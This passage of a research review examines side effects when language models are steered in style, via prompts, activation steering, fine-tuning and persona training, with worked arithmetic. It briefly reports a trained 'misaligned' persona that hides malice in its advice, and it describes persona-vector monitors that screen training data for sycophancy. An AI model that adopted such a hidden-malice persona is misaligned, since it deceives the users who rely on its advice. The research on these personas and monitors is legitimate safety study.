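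The main text describes steering with a prompt that still requested the original style, but the algorithm in the appendix uses a neutral prompt. If the appendix is right, the 36.7% steering figure for "concise" comes from a model with no instruction to be concise. The team also chose where to apply the steering by how strongly it raised the lost attribute, without checking whether it weakened the requested one.

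### Measuring style with formulas

Chang and colleagues measured attributes that a program can calculate instead of relying on a judge's win rates. An earlier workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (Chang, Wiens and colleagues, 2024), attributed models' poor control of style to side effects. In the full study, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite existing texts and measured four attributes before and after.

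| Attribute | How the program measures it | Values that become 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59, roughly a US school grade | 2.8 and 12.9 |
| Formality | Percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, minus percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, plus 100, all divided by 2 | 40.4 and 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Average length of a stretch of text before repeated words push the share of different words below a threshold, usually 0.72 | 44.8 and 128.5 |
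| Length | Number of words | 78 and 1,509 |

The last column covers the middle 95% of 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps. Every attribute is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space", and a rewrite request is an arrow from that point to another.

Let s be the source text, g the user's goal and o the model's output. The requested movement is d = g − s, the actual movement is m = o − s, and the error is e = g − o = d − m. The steering error is the length of e, |e|. It is zero only if the output has exactly the requested attributes.

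Chang and colleagues split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

e∥ = (e · d) / |d|

e⊥ = √( |e|² − e∥² )

The first part means that the model went too far or not far enough, and the second that it went sideways. Each is then divided by a suitable distance:

miscalibration = |e∥| / |d|

orthogonality = e⊥ / |m|

Since d has no sideways part, all the sideways error comes from the model's movement. Orthogonality is therefore the sideways share of that movement, which equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions. It is 0 when the model moves along the requested line and 1 when it moves at right angles to it.

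In an invented example, a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality the same, but the rewritten text has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8.

| Quantity | Difficulty | Formality | Length of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested movement d | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Actual movement m | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Error e | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.41 |

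Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the model made three-quarters of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80, because formality changed more than difficulty. On the original scales, the user asked for a text about four school grades harder and got one three grades harder and much more formal.

Orthogonality is harder to interpret when the user requests several changes. Suppose the user asks to raise both difficulty and formality by 0.4, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 but leaves formality unchanged. The actual movement is then 45 degrees away from the requested one, so orthogonality is 0.71 because the update was incomplete, even though it had no side effects on attributes the user wanted to keep.

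### Results on 2,048 goals

Chang and colleagues paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, making 2,048 rewriting tasks. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, chosen at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7. The prompts described small changes as "slightly" and large ones as "much", and the scoring used the same broad steps, so models didn't have to guess an exact number. Sampling the goals evenly gave rare requests, such as "more formal but shorter", as much weight as common ones.

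The models came from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, all now well behind the strongest models. Larger models made changes closer to the requested size: the median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Movement in random directions in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91, so the best model did follow the requests, though only loosely.

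Because every goal included three attributes, the 0.718 mixes side effects with uneven progress on the requested changes. In a narrower analysis that isolates the side effects, Llama 3.3 70B usually made the text more formal when the prompt asked for a harder text and did not mention formality. Its median steering error was also higher when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they had to move in the same direction (0.404).

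### Better wording, more attempts and more training

Prompt wording made little difference to side effects. The standard prompt already included an instruction not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing this instruction and adding specific editing advice, such as using fewer contractions, lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. But orthogonality remained high with every prompt, including those that had the model plan its edits first.

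Best-of-N sampling worked better. The model writes N versions, a program scores each one, and the user gets the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Its orthogonality of 0.673 was also lower than any model's on a single attempt. So even a small model can write texts with fewer side effects, though it seldom does on the first try. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a numerical goal and a way to score every attempt with little computation, which a user who types "make it wittier" doesn't have.

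In reinforcement learning, the model writes many rewrites, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on an easier task, in which the request was to change one of only two attributes, difficulty and formality. They tested it on 1,024 new tasks. The table gives averages, and the last two rows are versions trained to reduce only one part of the error.

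| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error reduced it by 60%, to well below the error of the best of 128 attempts. Nearly all of this gain came from making the requested change more accurately, while orthogonality rose slightly. This is partly because the original model had a miscalibration of 0.986, hardly better than the 1 that an unedited text gets. The original model copied the source in 135 of the 1,024 tasks, which avoided side effects but didn't make the requested change, while the trained model never did this.

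The last two rows show why one number isn't enough to judge a repair. The version trained only to avoid changing other attributes barely changed them, but its miscalibration was 1.463, worse than if it had left every text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also report that training separated the two attributes. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 when both had to move in the same direction and 0.330 when they had to move in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. But the gap closed mainly because the easier, same-direction requests got worse, possibly again because the model had stopped copying.

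Individual texts give better evidence of separation. One request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The original model used longer words, which added about seven school grades of difficulty. The trained model also used longer words, adding about 3.5 grades, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which lowered the difficulty by 3.9 grades.

### What formulas and judges can each detect

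A formula always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can check why a score changed. It also measures the size of a change, which allows the split into miscalibration and orthogonality. But it measures only the features it counts, such as sentence length. After training, the model rewrote a news story about a singer in exaggerated slang full of "like" and "totally". The reading-difficulty score rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the sentences had grown from 23 to 33 words, although most people would probably not call the chatty version three school grades harder. Part of the recorded side effect may therefore reflect a weakness of the formula.

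The main reason to use a judge is that no formula exists for attributes like "expert", "empathetic" or "condescending". The judge's errors on these attributes are difficult to estimate because there is no correct answer to compare with. Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare original and rewritten texts, and its choices matched the formulas about 84% of the time for length, 73% for difficulty and formality, and 67% for variety of vocabulary. Even the length figure does not purely measure the judge's accuracy, because the question was which text was more "verbose", and a long text need not be verbose. A test suite can use both methods, with formulas for attributes like length and a judge for the rest. If the judge detects a loss of expertise and the word count has halved, the tester can check for missing content first.

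### A fault of the model or a fact about language?

One view is that these attributes move together because they are linked in language itself. Hard-to-read texts are often formal, and a two-sentence answer has less room for expertise, whoever writes it. *APM* (2026) grouped the attributes of model replies by how they varied together. One group contrasts "verbose" and "sophisticated vocabulary" with "simple language" and "terse", and another contrasts "enthusiastic" with "dry" and "formal". Most readers would expect the same patterns in human writing. On this view, a developer who asks for brevity has to accept some loss of depth and should not count it as a fault of the model.

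The opposing view is that the model could change these attributes separately but doesn't. Best-of-N sampling found texts with smaller side effects, and the rewritten Reddit post was both more formal and slightly easier to read, so the language allows such combinations. The effects between "expert" and "efficient" also reverse depending on which one the prompt asks for. This counts against a simple explanation from language, because if the two attributes merely tended to occur together, asking for either should raise the other.

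Chang and colleagues tested this directly in a small study of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a statistical model to predict each attribute of Llama's rewrites from the source text and the request, then looked at how the unexplained changes were correlated. Several attributes that were positively correlated in the source texts had negatively correlated unexplained changes, so Llama had added couplings of its own. The result covers only one small model, and it doesn't establish that human editors would have avoided the same couplings.

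Models may also exaggerate real patterns. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 people to a short personality questionnaire and had them predict each person's answers to nine others. With Gemini 2.5, the correlations between traits had the same signs as in the human data but were about 1.42 times as strong. Every model they tested exaggerated to some degree. They attribute this to models leaving out the random error in people's answers, which weakens human correlations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when 37 models answered surveys as simulated people, traits that are distinct in human data merged into one.

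Both studies concern simulated questionnaire answers, so they are only indirect evidence about style. If the same holds for style, the direction of a side effect would often come from human writing, and part of its strength from the model. Training could reduce the model's contribution, but a developer would still have to decide how much depth to give up for brevity. To test this directly, researchers could give human writers the same instructions and measure how much less expertise their writing shows when they have to be concise. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues made this comparison.

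## Which other attributes move when one is steered inside the model, and can that be forecast?

A developer who steers a model's activations can make the steering stronger, weaker or negative, whereas a style word is either in a prompt or not. Varying the steering lets a tester measure how quickly every other attribute changes as one attribute rises. Ong and colleagues did this for their 67 behaviours, then tried to forecast the changes without steering the model.

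### How to compute one cell of the matrix

They used three open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built each behaviour's steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They steered each model at one layer near its middle, using h′ = h + α · n · v, where n is the average length of an activation at that layer. Setting α = 0.02 therefore adds a push 2% as long as a typical activation.

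Ong and colleagues kept a behaviour as a row of the matrix only if steering towards it raised the judge's score for that behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows for the three models. The other behaviours still have columns, because the judge can score a behaviour even if steering towards it failed.

Steering strength needs care, because side effects measured in degraded text would mostly reflect the degradation. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirate talk and narcissism. As they increased the strength, expression of the target behaviour typically rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question dropped throughout. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the same behaviours.

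To avoid this, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths at which each direction produced text that was not too repetitive and whose perplexity rose by at most 20%. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the unsteered model. The largest α within these limits was between 0.008 and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma model, but between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen, so effect sizes are comparable only within a model. The steering was also fairly mild, and stronger steering could cause larger side effects.

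The model then answered the six sets of 16 prompts, which range from broken code to messages from upset users, at five strengths with four samples each. For each prompt, the slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the rate at which the measured behaviour changes:

b = Σ (α − ᾱ) · s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here s is the judge's score for one output, α is the strength that produced it, and ᾱ is the average strength. The matrix entry M is the average of b over all 96 prompts. The reported effect is Δ = w · M, in points on the judge's scale, where w is the width of the safe range.

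Suppose a tester steers a model towards humour and measures empathy. The tester uses three prompts, one sample at each steering strength, and a safe range from −0.02 to 0.02.

| Prompt | α = −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry customer | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −16 |
| Anxious student | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −8 |
| Broken code | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

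For the angry customer, the calculation is

b = (−0.02 · 3.0 − 0.01 · 2.9 + 0.01 · 2.5 + 0.02 · 2.4) / 0.001 = −16

The average slope is (−16 − 8 + 0) / 3 = −8, and the range is 0.04 wide, so the effect is 0.04 · (−8) = −0.32 points. This is the change from the strongest push against humour to the strongest push towards it. A developer who only adds humour to the unsteered model would see about half that change.

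### How much moved

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed an effect larger than chance would explain, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the scale from 1 to 4, and in the two larger models more than a fifth exceeded half a point. In a small check, steering in random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

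The number of other behaviours that changed varied widely with the behaviour being steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The table shows some of the strongest effects in that model.

| Steered towards | Measured behaviour | Change |
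|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Driving towards a fix for the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what was asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for a beginner | +0.89 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

In most of these rows, steering changes how much the model elaborates. Ong and colleagues found that one such pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Each entry in the pattern is the product of two numbers, one for how much the steered behaviour makes the model elaborate and one for how the measured behaviour responds to elaboration. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise together, while punchy copy and minimal answers fall.

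The leading pattern became stronger, at 71% to 76% of the variance, when the team removed the part of each score that length predicted in unsteered text, so it can't be explained just by the judge giving long answers higher marks. In unsteered outputs, the leading pattern in the same judge's scores accounted for no more than 10% of the variance, which suggests that the link between these behaviours comes mainly from the steering. The link resembles the result for prompts, where asking for concise replies made the model less expert and less helpful.

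A tester can't measure elaboration alone, though. For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change lay outside this pattern. In the Gemma models, the pattern also accounted for less than half of the combined squared effects on four core safety behaviours. A developer could therefore hold the level of detail constant and still change how the model handles a risky request.

### Effects that reverse

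Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer mentions gaps in the evidence, while an answer that dwells on what the model doesn't know may not cover the rest of the subject.

Such reversals made up 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). They don't look like noise, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both effects kept their signs in both halves in at least 95% of the reversing pairs.

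The usual way to forecast these effects is to calculate the cosine similarity of two steering directions and expect similar directions to have similar effects. As in TED, the similarity is the same whichever behaviour comes first, so the forecast gets the sign of one effect wrong in every reversing pair.

Reversals alone can't explain how badly cosine similarity did. If 26% of pairs reverse, cosine similarity must get one of the two signs wrong in each of those pairs, which is 13% of all signs. The other 87% could still be right. But when the researchers fitted a line to the cosines and predicted the effects of behaviours left out of the fit, raw cosine similarity explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models and couldn't be identified without first measuring the matrix. A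 common safety check based on closeness to the model's refusal direction also failed, because closer directions did not tend to increase refusal more.

### Other tests of geometry

If overlapping directions caused the side effects, removing the overlap should remove them. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested this with the Big Five personality traits in two models with about 8 billion weights. They adjusted the five directions so that every pair was at right angles, steered each model towards and away from each trait, and had GPT-4o-mini score its answers to interview questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the adjusted directions. It gives the difference in scores between steering towards a trait and steering away from it, both for that trait and for the other traits that changed most and least.

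| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest side effect | Smallest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +2.90 | extraversion +3.00, neuroticism −3.00 | conscientiousness +1.90 |
| Conscientiousness | +2.89 | agreeableness +2.56 | extraversion −1.11 |
| Extraversion | +3.00 | neuroticism −2.50 | conscientiousness −0.38 |
| Agreeableness | +3.67 | neuroticism −3.11 | extraversion +2.44 |
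| Neuroticism | +3.25 | agreeableness −3.13 | openness −1.38 |

Steering towards openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Adjusting the directions hardly helped, and fluency was lower than in the team's earlier work with unadjusted directions.

The experiment has weaknesses. The adjusted directions kept 83% to 94% of the original trait signal, so it isn't surprising that they behaved much like the old ones. The judge may also have scored generally pleasant answers higher on several traits at once. Ong and colleagues checked for this with unsteered text, but Bhandari and colleagues did not report a similar check. Still, the result shows that even when two trait directions are at right angles, steering along one can change the score for the other.

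*PERSONA* (2026) reports a smaller side effect. Steering towards "nervous" raised the score for that trait by 83.8 points and the score for "careless", a correlated trait, by 15.4 points, or 18% as much. A developer might accept a side effect of that size, but this is only one pair of traits, and in the Big Five experiment many side effects were nearly as large as the intended change.

The geometry of the steering directions was more informative in a speech model. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, towards four emotions. The directions for angry, happy and surprised speech were almost as similar to one another as directions for the same emotion built from different speakers. The direction for sadness was clearly separate, and sadness was the only emotion for which a classifier scored the steered speech as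 high as real recordings. When Kuli steered towards anger with the words held fixed, the classifier gave "happy" an average probability of 0.33 and "angry" only 0.18.

Even here, the similarities between directions predicted which emotions the model would confuse better than they predicted which emotion it would express. The direction for anger was closest to the one for surprise, but steering toward anger made the voice sound happy. This may be because Moshi's unsteered voice already sounded somewhat happy and almost never angry or surprised. Removing half of the component that the emotions shared raised "angry" to 0.29 and halved "happy", but made surprise even harder to produce. Removing all of it nearly eliminated anger as well.

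Similarity may therefore indicate where interference is possible but not how strong it will be. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) reached that conclusion with a different method in six models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers described each behaviour by two directions instead of one, removed those directions from the activations, and measured how the model's preference between two fixed responses changed in other situations. Some pairs of behaviours with high overlap barely affected each other, and removing one behaviour often affected the other much more than the reverse. Removing a behaviour tended to have wider effects if its directions lay close to those most involved in the model's final choice. To predict these effects, the researchers therefore need to know how a behaviour connects to the output as well as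 how much two behaviours overlap.

### Forecasting by propagation

Ong and colleagues built their forecaster around the same missing information. Cosine similarity compares two directions at the layer where the push goes in, but the push then passes through more layers before it affects the text. The forecaster estimates what happens to it on the way, in four steps:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary outputs from the unsteered model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five further on, and have the judge score every output on all 67 behaviours.
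2. For each behaviour j, fit a probe, rⱼ. This is a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the activations at the later layer.
3. Fit a propagation map, W. This is a table of numbers that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour i, multiply its direction by the map and compare the result with the probe for each other behaviour.

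The predicted effect is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive result means the measured behaviour should rise, and a negative result means it should fall. The forecast uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one, so swapping the two behaviours can change the forecast.

To see this, suppose activations had only two entries. Let the direction for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the direction for disclosing uncertainty be (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 in either order. Suppose the map turns the first into (1, 0.5) and the second into (0.6, 1.1), and the probes are (0.5, −0.6) for thoroughness and (0.2, 0.4) for uncertainty. Then

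thoroughness → uncertainty: 1 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.4 = +0.40

uncertainty → thoroughness: 0.6 · 0.5 + 1.1 · (−0.6) = −0.36

The signs match the reversal that the team measured in Gemma, although these numbers are invented.

To test the forecaster, the researchers left out each steered behaviour in turn and compared its forecast effects with the measured ones. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 1 means the forecast ranked every effect correctly, from the largest fall to the largest rise.

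| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine adjusted for how activations usually vary | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The map improves the forecast, but the correlations are modest. Given the noise in the measurements, they could have reached 0.83 to 0.91. The figures also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in ordinary text. With all 67 behaviours, the forecaster's correlation drops to between 0.22 and 0.30. Copying from a similar behaviour works better, but it requires the matrix to have been measured already.

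The forecaster did better at predicting whether a behaviour would rise or fall. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. That baseline is low. Ong and colleagues report in an appendix that raw cosine similarity got 66% to 75% of the signs right among its own largest predictions, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Propagation has clearer advantages in that it orders effects better and covers more behaviours, since it doesn't need a working steering direction for the behaviour being measured.

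The forecast was worse at finding the largest effects. If a tester checked the five behaviours with the largest forecast effects for each steering direction, only 25% to 34% of those picks would be among the largest tenth of measured effects. Picking the five behaviours that moved most on average when the team steered other behaviours would raise this to between 42% and 54%. The size of an effect depends mainly on the behaviour being measured, which alone explains 34% to 49% of the variation. The steered behaviour explains only 5% to 15%.

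A developer could steer a handful of behaviours, find which behaviours' scores move every time, and always test those behaviours. The developer could also use the forecaster to choose other behaviours to test and to predict the direction of change. The behaviours with the most connections differed between models, so the developer would have to repeat this process for each new model.

Most of the remaining error came from the probes. On the smaller Gemma model, giving them the steered model's real activations instead of the map's estimate did not improve the correlation. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlation to 0.65. The original probes evidently miss much of the information about side effects in the activations, probably because they had been fitted only to ordinary text. But refitting requires steered outputs, which the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary.

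### Steering with less collateral change

A forecast can tell a developer what to check, but some side effects might be avoidable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least disruptive way to bring an activation a given distance towards the target. They define collateral damage as

C = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is a table of weights calculated from the model's activations on ordinary text. A change costs more along directions that the model uses heavily. If one direction has a weight of 4 and another a weight of 1, a shift of 0.1 costs 4 · 0.1² = 0.04 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The method searches for the x with the lowest cost, while keeping the length of the activation and its similarity to the target direction fixed.

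In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on six standard benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Part of this correlation is expected because the researchers varied the steering strength, and stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy. The weighting itself made little difference to accuracy, changing the average in four models by between −0.25 and +0.33 percentage points compared with simply rotating the activation towards the target.

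The measure also adds up changes in all directions, so a low total can include a large change in one attribute. The benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used cover knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, but not manner. A developer who used the method to make an assistant funnier would still have to score its answers for empathy and condescension.

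## How does fine-tuning shift a model's character across many traits?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so affects every later conversation, whereas a developer can delete a style word from a prompt or turn steering down. Companies deliberately use fine-tuning to give assistants a personality, which they call character training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the core method for shaping the default manner of leading models. Ordinary benchmarks often miss its effects, partly because companies adjust the personality in small steps. Fine-tuning for some other purpose can also change a model's character by accident.

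Human personality questionnaires are a poor way to compare a base model with a modified one. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) found that models refused nearly half the questions on standard questionnaires, and that 62% of their answers on one Big Five questionnaire changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The team therefore wrote 8,000 multiple-choice questions that ask for advice about a situation, such as whether someone who walks to clear their mind should keep inviting friends. Two of the four options suit a person high in the trait being tested and two suit a person low in it.

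Refusals fell to about 3%, although roughly 30% of answers still depended on the order of the options. On the new test, alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, changed many traits together. It raised agreeableness and conscientiousness, and lowered extraversion, openness and the "Dark Triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. But multiple-choice answers don't show tone, so testing a model's manner requires free text.

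### Making the model choose between two traits

Maiya and colleagues infer a model's character from its choices, using their list of 144 trait words. In a system prompt, they give the model two of the words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instruct it to adopt one for the whole conversation without revealing which. The model then answers a random message from a real chatbot user, and the language model GLM 4.5 Air judges which of the two traits the answer shows. They collect 25,000 such choices and convert them into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players.

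Each trait has a rating R. The ratings of traits A and B give the expected chance that the model picks A:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After each choice, the rating of A becomes

R_A′ = R_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if the model picked A and 0 if it picked B, and K limits how far one result can move a rating. Suppose "gentle" has a rating of 1100, "blunt" has 1000, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The expected chance of "gentle" is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. If the judge detects gentleness, "gentle" gains 32 · (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points and "blunt" loses 11.5. If the judge detects bluntness, "gentle" loses 32 · 0.64 = 20.5 points and "blunt" gains them, because the result was less likely. A gap of 200 points means that the model should pick the higher-rated trait 76% of the time, and a gap of 400 points means 91%.

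The 144 words form 10,296 possible pairs, so 25,000 choices cover each pair only two or three times. But each word appears in about 350 choices, which is enough for a reasonable ranking. The tester runs the procedure before and after fine-tuning and compares the ratings.

### Eleven personas on three models

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas include a humorous assistant, an over-apologetic one, a loving one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and a misaligned one that hides malice in its advice. For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as a declaration that the assistant isn't afraid to tease gently. GLM 4.5 Air answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained the small model to answer more like GLM and less as it had before. The small model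 then wrote 12,000 reflections on its new character and conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

The ratings changed in ways that made sense for each persona. In Llama, the loving and flourishing personas both lowered traits like arrogance, but the loving version became gentler and more contemplative, while the flourishing version became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. The misaligned version became more argumentative and less remorseful. The written statements mostly describe what the assistant should do, so Maiya and colleagues interpret the drop in opposing traits as a sign that the models learned the statements' broader intent as well as their literal content.

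The three models also became more alike. Before training, Qwen tended to choose "methodical" and "formal", Llama preferred a "colloquial" manner, and Gemma leaned towards "excitable" and even "anxious". The average rank correlation between their ratings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving persona. Each model's ratings also became more spread out, which means its preferences were stronger. Part of this agreement probably arose because all three models learned to imitate the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, so it may have found traits especially easy to recognise when they were expressed in its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges and classifiers could make the results biased or circular.

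They also ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas. They concluded that character training barely affects general ability, except in the misaligned persona, whose instructions included giving misleading advice. Qwen's individual scores are less reassuring. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true statements over popular falsehoods, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | MMLU | Average of all five |
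|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 74.1 | 61.3 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 62.3 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 73.5 | 57.4 |

Qwen's flourishing persona is supposed to tell people hard truths, but it scores about 7 points lower on TruthfulQA than the original model. The standard errors are a little over 1 point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The average across benchmarks doesn't reveal this loss because the persona gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande. Llama's flourishing version lost 3 points on TruthfulQA and Gemma's gained slightly, so the large drop may be specific to Qwen.

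### What the ratings leave out

An Elo update adds to one trait the points it takes from another, so the total never changes. If ten traits gain 200 points each, the other 134 must lose an average of about 15. Since some traits must fall whenever others rise, the informative result is which traits fell.

For the same reason, Elo cannot show all traits rising together. If fine-tuning made a model exaggerate every trait, so that its bluntness was harsher and its gentleness more sugary, the ratings could stay the same. A rating can even move in the opposite direction from the trait. A model that becomes somewhat more sycophantic and much more loving may choose "sycophantic" less often than before when "loving" is the alternative. The tester needs graded scores for sycophancy to find out whether the model now flatters users more.

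Another problem is that the model is told to choose between traits. A model that never flatters anyone in ordinary use will sometimes have to pick between "sycophantic" and "arrogant", so its choices show how it responds to that instruction, not how it behaves with users. Maiya and colleagues tried three wordings, which asked for the trait the model would most like to adopt, the one that feels most like it, or one at random. Comparing them tests whether a preference is stable across wordings, but all three force a choice.

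In another of their experiments, which is closer to normal use, the original model gave a first answer, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model gave the second answer. A classifier then predicted the persona from the second answer. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. The trained character therefore appears even when the user doesn't ask for any trait. But the classifier can only choose among the 11 intended personas, so it cannot detect an unplanned trait.

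A company with many users can look at real conversations instead. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 of them to compare the values that different Claude models express. The researchers compressed a list of more than 3,000 values from earlier work into four axes. An axis might run from emotional warmth to rigour. No instruction forces the model to pick a trait, but the axes are also relative, so a model that became both warmer and more rigorous might not move along this one at all. A developer who copies the method also has to compare similar conversations, because the users of two models may ask for different things.

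### Persona vectors as a monitor

The tests described so far all need a judge to read finished answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a different kind of measurement, based on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Finding it starts with only a description of the trait, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under test answers questions under both prompts, and the tester computes the vector v from the two sets of answers in the same way as a steering direction.

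To use it as a monitor, the tester adds nothing to the activations and only measures how far they lie along v. This length is the projection:

p = (a · v) / |v|

The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait. Comparing projections on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning gives an estimate of how far the training has moved the model.

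Testers can also use the projection to screen data before training. For each example, they compare the activations for the training answer with those for the base model's own answer. An example with a large difference along v is likely to push the model towards the trait. This can catch examples that an ordinary content filter would miss.

An invented example with two-entry activations shows the arithmetic. Let the vector for sycophancy be (3, 4), which has length 5.

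| What the tester measures | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering a prompt | (2, 1) | (3·2 + 4·1) / 5 = 2.0 |
| Training answer to the same prompt | (4, 2) | (3·4 + 4·2) / 5 = 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, answering the prompt | (3, 3) | (3·3 + 4·3) / 5 = 4.2 |

The training answer lies 2.0 further along the vector than the base model's answer, so it would have been flagged before training. Training moved the model 2.2 along the vector.

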